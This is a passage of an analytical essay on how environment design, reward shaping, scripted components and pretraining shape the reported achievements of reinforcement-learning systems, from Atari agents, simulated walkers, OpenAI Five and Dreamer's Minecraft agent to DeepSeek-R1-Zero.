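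Atari agents also depend on details of the games staying the same. *HackAtari* (2024) describes software that alters Atari games by overwriting parts of the console's memory during play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used it to test agents trained on the original games. The table gives typical scores before and after some of the changes. IMPALA, an actor-critic system that collects experience from many copies of a game, used a more complex network in these tests.

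| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 to −15 | 18 to −15 | 9 to 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 to 0 | 31 to 8 | 33 to 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 to 19 | 13,525 to 0 | 6,244 to 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball colored red | 123 to 4 | 391 to 4 | 303 to 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks colored red | 123 to 144 | 391 to 413 | 303 to 247 |
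| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 to 235,031 | 29,288 to 4,244 | 166,881 to 878,106 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. DQN went from 27 crossings to none when the traffic was stopped, although this should make the game trivial. The last two rows show that not every change is harmful. Across all the variations, every type of agent lost a large part of its score, but IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players. Blüml and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for IMPALA's result, including how it collects data, but did not test them separately.

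About 130 people who were not professional players tested the difficulty of the altered games. Each person practiced one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games and lower in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. People already know what a road is when they first play Freeway, so the test did not compare two learners that started from nothing. It does show that most of the changes made the games no harder for someone who understood them. *HackAtari* provides another check by showing that agents can learn altered games, including the changed Pong, if they train on them.

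Scores before and after a change are not always directly comparable. Punching monkeys earns points in Kangaroo, for example, so removing the monkeys also removes a source of points. But the player can still earn points by collecting fruit and reaching the joey, so a score near zero means the agents had almost stopped doing either.

Pong is the clearest example of what the original environment supplied, because the game's code did part of the ball-tracking that an observer would credit to the agent. The game's programmers made the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down, so the paddle's height indicated roughly where the ball was. Agents learned to use the opponent's position to return the ball, and they failed when the opponent stopped moving. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent would not have exposed this reliance on the opponent, because they highlight the ball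 and both paddles.

These agents had trained with sticky actions, so they were not replaying a memorized sequence. Finding out which parts of the screen they depended on requires changing the game. Agents given the positions of objects instead of pixels coped well with new colors but still lost much of their score in most games where the rules or movements had changed.

The agents did learn skills despite these failures, which also don't imply that somebody told them what to do. The CoinRun agents learned to run and jump through levels they had never seen, and DQN learned to return the ball in Pong as long as the opponent behaved as usual. The failures show that descriptions such as "learned to collect coins" or "learned to track the ball" overstate what the agents learned, because part of the problem was always solved for them in the training environment.

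An agent that passes the test may still depend on features that people didn't choose to change, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. More thorough tests are becoming easier to run. *JAXtari* (2026) describes rebuilt Atari games whose source code researchers can edit directly instead of working through the console's memory.

### What each test can establish

| Test | Can establish | Cannot establish |
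|---|---|---|
| Replace a hand-made setting with a learned one | Whether the agent needs people to choose that setting, and whether their choice suits other tasks | What the parts that nobody replaced contribute |
| Train a simpler learner in the same environment | How far the environment and interface can carry a weak method | That the environment contributed little, if the simple learner fails |
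| Change the environment after training | Which constant features of training the behavior depends on | That the behavior depends on no other such features, if the agent succeeds |

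## Three systems examined in full: simulated walkers, Dota 2 and Minecraft

Research papers often leave out engineering that a working system needs. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues, 2021) names reward shaping, splitting a large task into smaller ones, and curricula, which start an agent on easier tasks. It describes such tricks as common, "if not necessary", for winning competitions. The developers of simulated walkers, a Dota 2 program and a Minecraft agent published enough detail to compare their claims with most of what they supplied to the systems.

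### Simulated walkers

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained several simulated bodies to cross difficult terrain with a simple reward based on forward progress. They report that the agents learned to run, jump, crouch and turn "without explicit reward-based guidance". They acknowledge that designers usually adjust the reward until it produces a particular movement, or derive it from demonstrations. They varied the terrain instead. An agent rewarded only for moving forward has to jump to get past a hurdle, so the people who built the obstacle course still influenced which movements earned reward.

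Designers make many choices besides the reward, even for walking on flat ground. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) changed these other choices one at a time in *Learning to Locomote*, using standard walkers in the Bullet physics simulator. They trained every version ten times with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions.

The walkers observe numbers rather than images, including the body's speed, the direction of a distant target, the joint angles and whether each foot is touching the ground. Removing the contact information lowered the final score of Ant, which has six points of contact with the ground, but not the scores of three simpler bodies. Adding the position of each joint helped Humanoid learn faster but did not change its final score.

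For actions, an engineer can let the policy set the torque at each joint directly or let it choose a target angle. In the second case, a small hand-written controller calculates the torque τ:

τ = −kₚ(q − q̄) − k_d q̇

Here q is the joint's current angle, q̄ is the target and q̇ is the joint's speed. The engineer picks the constants kₚ and k_d. If kₚ is 50 and a motionless joint is 0.2 radians short of its target, the controller applies a torque of 10. The second term slows the joint as it moves.

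Target angles often sped up early learning but sometimes lowered the final score. They also make it easy to stand still, because an agent can hold a pose by choosing the same angles at every step. Standing earned a survival bonus, so some agents got stuck doing only that. The problem was worst for the two-legged Walker2D, so Reda and colleagues trained it from more varied starting poses for the first 180,000 steps, then switched back to the usual start.

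The best action repeat was 1 for Hopper and Walker2D, 2 for Ant, and 3 or 4 for Humanoid, while HalfCheetah did about equally well with any of these values.

The size of the survival bonus determined whether the Walker2D agent learned to walk. With no bonus, training tended to produce an agent that fell forward. With a bonus of 5 per timestep, the agent kept its balance but never took a step. With a bonus of 1, the simulator's default, it learned to walk and scored far higher than the others, even though the test score excluded the bonus. A researcher who accepts the default gets a working value without searching for it.

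Episodes ended after 1,000 steps or, for most of the bodies, after a fall. Pardo and colleagues recommend not treating the time limit as a real ending. When Reda and colleagues made this change, performance on Ant and HalfCheetah improved significantly.

The standard environments also start every episode in almost the same pose. Reda and colleagues instead drew each joint's starting angle from a chosen fraction of its full range. The table compares agents trained on those varied starts with agents trained on the standard start. Both groups were tested on the varied starts.

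| Body | Range of starting angles | Score after varied starts | Score after standard start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Full | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | Full | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| Hopper | 30% | 1,358 | 761 |
| Walker2D | 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | Full | 585 | 10 |

Walker2D scored 2,459 in the standard test, where it starts from the familiar pose. That score does not measure how well it walks from other poses, and most of the skill disappeared when its limbs started in different positions. Training from varied starts made learning harder but produced more robust agents, except in HalfCheetah, which is stable enough to settle into similar positions from almost any start.

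Motor strength affects how a simulated walker moves. Reda and colleagues describe earlier experiments that multiplied the torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Agents with stronger motors earned higher rewards, and those with motors below a certain strength couldn't walk at all. But strong motors also allow unnatural movements, so Reda and colleagues suggest starting with high limits and lowering them during training.

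These experiments used simple bodies and mainly one algorithm, so the best values may differ for other bodies and algorithms. Reda and colleagues also defend such choices, arguing that animals quickly learn to move partly because reflexes and built-in rhythms restrict what they have to learn. A well-designed environment may therefore only give a robot what evolution gave animals. That is a good reason to design environments carefully, but it also implies that the learner doesn't start from nothing.

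Nobody showed these agents how to walk or wrote down the sequence of joint movements. But a human choice still guided the solution, because a single constant in the reward determined whether the agents walked, fell or stood still.

### The reward for a real four-legged robot

Engineers who want a policy to work on a physical robot usually specify much more. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learns in simulation, using a reward with 14 terms, and then walks in the real world.

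| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Match with the commanded speed | 5 |
| Angular velocity | Match with the commanded turning rate | 5 |
| Gait | Whether the chosen legs step together and the others alternate | 10 |
| Feet air time | Time each foot spends in the air, relative to 0.175 seconds | 5 |
| Foot clearance | Foot height relative to 8 centimeters | 5 |
| Action smoothness | Change from one action to the next | −1.5 |
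| Air time variance | Differences between the feet in time off the ground | −1 |
| Base motion | Rolling and pitching of the body | −2 |
| Base orientation | Tilt of the body | −5 |
| Foot slippage | Movement of a foot while it touches the ground | −1 |
| Foot force | Squared forces on the feet | −0.00002 |
| Joint torque | Effort at the joints | −0.0005 |
| Joint acceleration | Changes in joint speed | −0.0002 |
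| Joint velocity | Joint speed | −0.015 |

The first two terms measure whether the robot goes where its operator wants, and the rest describe how it should get there. The weights are hard to compare directly because the terms have different units. For example, if each foot presses down with 50 newtons, the four squared forces add up to 10,000 and the penalty is 0.2, despite the tiny weight.

The gait term has the largest weight. Four legs form six pairs, and the formula rewards two pairs for moving together and the other four for alternating. If the two synchronized pairs are diagonal, the result is a trot. The policy still has to solve the hard problem of learning which joint movements produce this pattern while keeping the robot upright. But the pattern itself came from the reward formula, so it would be wrong to say that the gait "emerged".

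Such rewards may need changing even for another robot doing the same job. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), which covers several makes of four-legged robot, keeps the different reward weights that engineers had already optimized for each one and gives Spot its own set of reward functions. These weights count as domain knowledge about a particular body under Silver and colleagues' test of what would need replacing.

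Long lists of reward terms are not always necessary, however. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), rewards for humanoid robots have often had more than 20 terms. The researchers used a much shorter list that mainly rewarded matching the commanded speed and turning rate. The same terms worked on two robots, the G1 and the T1, and with three learning algorithms. They also varied the physics and pushed the simulated robots during training. As in Heess and colleagues' work, a more demanding environment partly took the place of additional reward terms.

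### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building called the ancient in each other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities, and a typical game lasts about 45 minutes. In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

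Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that self-play reinforcement learning "can achieve superhuman performance on a difficult task". This claim is more limited than the one made for AlphaGo Zero. They use "from scratch" to mean restarting training with new weights, not learning without human knowledge.

At each step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers from the game's software instead of an image of the screen. The numbers described up to 189 units, along with the terrain, items and timers, and included each unit's health over the last 16 steps and the time until an approaching projectile would hit. Berner and colleagues tried to include only information that a human player could obtain, but a person has to click around the map and open menus to see it all. They chose this format because they wanted to study strategy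 rather than vision, and because drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed.

The program acted on every fourth frame, which gave it about 20,000 decisions per game. Each time, it chose an action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and details such as the target. Hand-written filters removed many actions that couldn't work at that moment. Depending on the hero, between 8,000 and 80,000 combinations were typically available. The program's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250.

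Hand-written rules handled several parts of play:

- which abilities a hero improved as it gained levels
- which items a hero bought, and in what order
- which items it kept ready for use
- how the courier, a unit that delivers items, moved around the map

Berner and colleagues believe the program could eventually have played better without these scripts, but they saw no reason to remove them once it was superhuman. They also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and removed items that let a player control several units at once, so the program beat OG at a restricted version of Dota 2.

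Training games assigned heroes at random, so choosing them before a Dota 2 match required another method. The engineers used the network's learned estimate of each team's chance of winning to rate all 4,900,896 possible line-ups. They then wrote a search for the choice that would leave the opponent with the lowest chance of winning, assuming the opponent made its best reply.

### Paying for progress in Dota 2

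A program rewarded only for winning has to learn which of its thousands of decisions mattered. Team members who knew Dota 2 therefore wrote a more detailed reward at the start of the project and made only minor changes later.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 |
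| Taking all the health of the enemy's ancient | 5 |
| Unlocking "mega" creeps, stronger computer-controlled soldiers | 4 |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Spending one unit of gold without using the courier | 0.0006 |
| Restoring a hero from no health to full health | 2 |
| Restoring a hero's mana (magical energy) from none to full | 0.75 |
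| Denying a creep, by killing one's own before the enemy can | 0.15 |
| Landing the last hit on a creep | −0.16 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Losing one's own hero | −1 |
| Losing the courier | −2 |
| Each second in the wrong lane, or path across the map | −0.15 |

Kills and last hits also bring gold and experience, so the negative rewards for them keep the total reward from getting too large without discouraging either.

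A barracks appears to be worth more than a win, but the engineers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the game began. After 30 minutes, the factor is 0.216, so a barracks is worth 1.3 points and a win is still worth 5. Without this adjustment, the program would have concentrated on late play, when heroes are stronger and collect rewards faster. The engineers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss.

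Another formula controlled how much teammates shared. If ρ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

The engineers called τ "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 5 points and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 1. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 3.8 points and each teammate 0.3. With τ at 1, all five receive 1 point. The engineers started with a low τ so that each hero could learn from the results of its own actions, then raised it to encourage teamwork.

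Berner and colleagues modeled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping but note that the method's guarantees don't apply. To see how much the extra rewards mattered, they trained a smaller version rewarded only for winning and penalized only for losing. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently and reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat OG. A difference of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80 percent of games.

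The experiment shows that an agent could learn competent play from the win signal alone, given the same observations, actions and scripts as the agent with the detailed reward. The agent with the detailed reward learned much faster, but the reward wasn't the only difference, because the engineers had also changed the win-only agent's horizon from three minutes to an hour. The gap between 155 and 254 doesn't measure the value of shaping either, because the stronger program trained for far longer on far more hardware.

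### Ten months of changes

Each training episode was a complete game of Dota 2, so the game's rules determined when it ended. The engineers randomized the heroes and varied the items to expose the program to different situations. The program played 80 percent of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones.

Over ten months, the engineers changed the program more than twenty times while it was training, a process they called "surgery." Some changes added observations or actions, one doubled the size of the network's memory layer, and others adapted the program to new releases of Dota 2. To add an input without damaging existing skills, the engineers set its new connections to zero, so the network behaved as before at first and could learn to use the input later. They also changed settings such as the learning rate and the horizon when progress slowed, and reversed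 changes that didn't help.

This history makes it hard to tell how much the final program's performance depended on interventions during training. Berner and colleagues tested this by training a second program, Rerun, from new random weights in the final environment. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, with a much simpler schedule of changes to four settings. Rerun won over 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five.

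Rerun shows that a network didn't need to go through the earlier versions to become this strong. Surgery may even have held the original program back. But Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have trained Rerun without the lessons of the first ten months. Although Rerun's weights were new, the engineers had used what they learned from the first run to design its environment, reward and network.

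The claim that OpenAI Five learned without human examples is nearly true. It learned its tactics from self-play, but the engineers drew some of the random item purchases in training from records of what people buy. According to Berner and colleagues, this was the system's only use of data from human games. The rewards, scripts and observations contain a lot of knowledge about Dota 2, but Berner and colleagues didn't claim that the system used minimal domain knowledge.

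The Dota 2 program developed some tactics of its own, such as moving heroes around the map more often than people do and taking well-judged risks with badly wounded ones. However, Berner and colleagues think the detailed reward probably influenced its style.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft takes place in a randomly generated world of blocks that players can break, collect and turn into tools. To get a diamond, a player has to make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes.

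Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, report that their program, Dreamer, was to their knowledge the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft "from scratch without human data or curricula". Dreamer trains a world model, a network that predicts the results of Dreamer's actions. Its actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model generates. Like MuZero, Dreamer learns how its environment works instead of receiving a simulator, but it doesn't search ahead when it plays.

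The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the task in its abstract as learning "from pixels and sparse rewards", but it later lists other inputs. Besides a 64-by-64 color image, the agent receives its health, hunger and breath, the item it is holding, exact counts of everything it is carrying, and the largest number of each item it has held so far in the episode. These maximum counts show which rewards the agent has already collected, which matters because each reward is available only once.

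The agent has 25 actions, which PyPI's *Minecraft Diamond Env*, the page for the released environment, lists in full:

| Type | Actions |
|---|---|
| Movement and basic actions | Do nothing, attack, jump, move in four directions, turn the view in four directions |
| Crafting | Planks, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, iron pickaxe, furnace |
| Smelting | Iron ingot |
| Placing | Dirt, crafting table, furnace |
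| Equipping | Wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, iron pickaxe |

Minecraft has over 350 recipes, but this list offers only eight, all steps toward a diamond, so the agent chooses only among items worth making. The list also removes most of the work of making them. An agent that has the materials and meets any other conditions can make an item with a single command, while a person has to open a menu and arrange the ingredients with the mouse. If the agent chooses among the 25 actions at random, it will pick a given recipe once every 25 steps on average, or every 1.25 seconds at 20 steps a second.

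The reward follows the same route. The agent earns 1 point the first time in each episode that it obtains each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The eight recipe commands produce eight of these items, and the agent has to mine the other four. The agent also loses 0.01 points for each heart of health it loses and gains 0.01 points for each heart it recovers. Hafner and colleagues didn't test whether this small health reward helped.

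The milestones probably matter because Dreamer heavily discounts later rewards. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play. A reward one minute away has less than 3 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward five minutes away has practically none. If the agent were rewarded only for the diamond, collecting its first log would have almost no value. The milestones mark out a route that people already knew, though they aren't a curriculum in the usual sense, because the task stays the same throughout training.

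Episodes end when the player dies or after 30 minutes. The original environment ended each one as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, sometimes before it had picked up the diamond and received the reward. Hafner and colleagues found this problem by having people play the game and removed the early ending. They also made the jump command hold its key down for 200 milliseconds, because a single step was too short to trigger a jump.

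### Faster block breaking

The most important change to the game may be that blocks break faster. In the first version of the preprint, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) say that they increased the breaking speed, following earlier work, and list this among their limitations. In the revised version, they write that they follow "the block breaking setting of prior work", from which a reader can't tell what the setting does.

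Normally, a player has to keep attacking a block until it breaks, and loses progress by stopping. This is hard for an agent that picks each action with some randomness. Suppose a block takes three seconds, or 60 steps, to break, and the agent has a 90 percent chance of attacking at each step. The agent will break it without interruption only about once in 560 attempts. If the block takes six steps, the agent will succeed 53 percent of the time. An agent that still acts entirely at random would have no realistic chance of breaking the slower block.

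In another Minecraft environment, by MineDojo, breaking a log by hand normally takes four or five repeated attacks, but only one at ten times the normal speed, according to its documentation. Hafner and colleagues suggest that building suitable assumptions into the agent could make the speed-up unnecessary. The speed-up is reasonable, because an agent that has difficulty holding down a key may still be able to plan a long task, but it makes the game easier than the one people play.

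### What the algorithm contributed

Hafner and colleagues trained other algorithms on the same Minecraft task, with the same actions and rewards, so the results show how well different algorithms could do with this set-up. Obtaining all the items is worth 12 points. After 100 million steps, average returns were 9.1 for Dreamer, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO.

The milestones and commands were therefore enough for ordinary algorithms to get about halfway, and several reached the iron pickaxe. None of them found a diamond, but all ten Dreamer agents found at least one during training. Hafner and colleagues tuned the settings of the competing algorithms but ran Dreamer with the same settings they used for more than 150 other tasks. This is strong evidence that Dreamer did better because of its learning method and that its settings contained little knowledge of Minecraft.

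Dreamer found diamonds but not reliably, collecting them in only 0.4 percent of episodes by the end of training. Scientific American (2025) quotes Hafner's estimate that finding one takes about nine days of continuous play. The preprint, however, gives about nine days as the computing time for a whole training run, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel. At normal speed, a person would need about 58 days to play 100 million steps.

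### Human videos and a real keyboard

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent with a harder interface and more human help. The agent used ordinary keyboard and mouse controls and had to craft items through the game's menus. It learned to imitate people from a large collection of online videos, after the researchers had paid contractors about $2,000 for recordings that included their key presses and mouse movements. It then learned to get diamonds through reinforcement learning.

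| | Dreamer | VPT |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples | None | Online videos and contractors' recordings |
| Controls | 25 commands | Keyboard and mouse |
| Crafting | One command per item | Through the game's menus |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Computing | 1 GPU for 9 days | 720 GPUs for 9 days |

The success rates don't show which method is better, because the agents faced different versions of the task. VPT also differs from Dreamer in both its controls and its use of human examples, so the comparison can't show how much each difference affected the results. Separating the two effects would require testing an agent with Dreamer's algorithm, VPT's controls and no human examples.

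*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer's successor, Dreamer 4, which is closer to VPT's approach. It uses a keyboard and mouse and crafts through the menus. At this level of control, the 20 minutes a person needs to find a diamond amount to 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,500 hours of the contractors' recordings and never practiced in the game itself. Its controls are much closer to a person's than Dreamer's were, but it can no longer be said to learn without human data.

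For the 2025 Dreamer result, "without human data" is accurate, and so is the claim that the algorithm needed no tuning for Minecraft. "From scratch" would mislead a reader who takes it to mean that the agent worked out for itself which items lead to a diamond. The action list named those items, and the agent received a reward for each of them.

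## Language models trained with reinforcement learning from zero examples

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a name like AlphaGo Zero's but a very different starting point. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which developers usually fine-tune on examples of good answers before they begin reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, DeepSeek's engineers skipped this fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so "Zero" refers to the number of worked solutions they gave it between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

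AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, whereas R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mainly web pages and e-books. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of step-by-step reasoning. R1-Zero thus learned from human examples of reasoning during pretraining. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

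Unlike R1-Zero, the company's main model, DeepSeek-R1, learned from example solutions before its own reinforcement learning. Its engineers collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite the rest in the same way. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero when it reasons, and the developers warn that this lifelike style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

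### From a question to an update

Each part of a reinforcement learning problem has a counterpart in this kind of language model training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the question plus the answer so far, and an action as the choice of the next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches its length limit.

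If the possible actions are the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary, a policy that chose at random would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so reinforcement learning from random weights would almost never find a reward. The base model makes the search possible because it already gives sensible continuations a high probability.

Each question used to train R1-Zero appeared inside a template, a fixed text describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the template, the assistant first thinks about the problem and then answers, with labelled tags around each part. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a verifier scored them by comparing mathematical answers with a reference answer and running programs on test cases. A separate format reward, weighted equally with the verifier's score, encouraged the model to put its reasoning inside the tags.

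The update rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model gives four answers to "3x + 5 = 20", and the verifier awards 1 point for a correct answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

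| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 1 | 1.73 |
| x = 15 | 0 | −0.58 |
| x = 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| x = 25 | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective. The tokens of the correct answer become more likely, and those of the wrong answers less likely. PPO normally needs a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. It also subtracts a small penalty for moving away from a reference model:

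β (π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1)

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and reference models give to an answer. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The engineers set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps.

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 15 percent of the time will get at least one of 16 attempts right in 93 percent of groups. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, that will happen in only 1.6 percent of groups. The method therefore depends on a base model that can already solve some of the problems.

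Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions and 512 answers, so the full run of 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent, well above the average human competitor's score.

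### What people supplied

| Part | What DeepSeek's engineers chose |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code |
| Questions | 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic |
| Template | Reasoning first, then the answer, each inside tags |
| Verifier | Reference answers, program tests and a format check |
| Length limit | 32,768 tokens per answer, later 65,536 |

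The verifier limited R1-Zero's training to questions with answers that a program could check. The engineers left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily judge them, and they made every science question multiple-choice.

The engineers doubled the length limit after 8,200 steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that answer length and performance both jumped as a result. The paper also describes the steady growth in the model's thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That may be a fair description of the gradual growth, since the engineers didn't reward length, but it doesn't fit the jump.

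The developers conclude that the base model already had substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power were the key to unlocking it. Their claim that reinforcement learning makes human-written reasoning examples unnecessary applies only to the stage after pretraining.

### Base models, templates and longer answers

Liu and colleagues examined how much of this behavior was present before reinforcement learning. They gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models and checked whether each model answered them or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer without a template. Models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which many researchers had used to reproduce R1-Zero, answered every question without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers,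 which would already have given the models something close to fine-tuning.

For Qwen, a template could even hide existing ability. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests before any reinforcement learning.

| Input format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
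| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The larger model starts at zero accuracy with R1-Zero's template, so a researcher who began there could credit reinforcement learning with all of its later accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model with each format, and it reached about 40 percent every time, given suitable questions. It therefore appeared to gain 32 points with R1-Zero's template but only 7 with the question alone. They believe an unsuitable template destroys ability that training then rebuilds.

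The choice of training questions mattered more when the template suited the model poorly. With R1-Zero's template, a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score. With Qwen's own template, the best result came from training on grade-school problems, although the tests were much harder. Grade-school problems can't have taught the model the advanced mathematics in those tests, so training probably made it more reliable at using what it already knew.

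DeepSeek's engineers also reported an "aha moment", when R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" more often while reconsidering its work. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of self-correction in DeepSeek-V3-Base, including the words "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero did it more often, so reinforcement learning strengthened a habit the base model already had. Answers with more self-correction were not necessarily more accurate.

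Part of the growth in length may come from the update rule, because the usual version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, each token in the short answer gets a penalty of 0.0058, and each token in the long one only 0.00058. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

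Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Accuracy held up, and wrong answers became much shorter. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* includes no division by length, so it isn't clear whether the bias affected R1-Zero itself. But all five open-source versions of PPO for language models that Liu and colleagues checked divided by length, although PPO's published objective does not. Castro found the same kind of gap between formula and code in Atari research.

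Researchers have also tested what pretraining contributes by changing it. Reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. After additional pretraining on mathematical text, reinforcement learning with the same algorithm and reward improved it much more, so the difference came from the text.

### Training on random rewards

An even simpler test keeps the whole procedure but makes the reward meaningless. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4 percent before this training.

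| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since a random draw set the reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. A 20-point gain from reinforcement learning therefore does not show that the reward taught this model any mathematics. By contrast, Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse.

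Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a behavior learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers and then predicted the output, although it could not run the code. These answers were correct much more often than the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to about 95 percent. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama's scores by more than 20 points.

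PPO's clipping, which GRPO inherits, seems to be the reason random rewards can strengthen a model's habits. Suppose the limit ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 50 percent when the model wrote its answers. During the updates that follow, clipping keeps that probability between about 40 and 60 percent. If it drifts above 60, rewards can't push it further up, but penalties can still push it down. Below 40, the reverse is true. Random rewards therefore don't push this token's probability up or down overall.

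If a token starts with a probability of 85 percent, the upper limit is 102 percent, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. The lower limit of 68 percent still applies, so on average clipping raises the token's probability and strengthens the model's existing tendencies. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer improved results consistently, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

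In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open. In a February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation. Clipping may matter less for DeepSeek's models, because the engineers set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which lets a token become 11 times as likely before clipping applies. Shao and colleagues also didn't test DeepSeek-V3-Base, so their results can't show how much of R1-Zero's gain would have occurred with random rewards.

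### Test questions in the pretraining text

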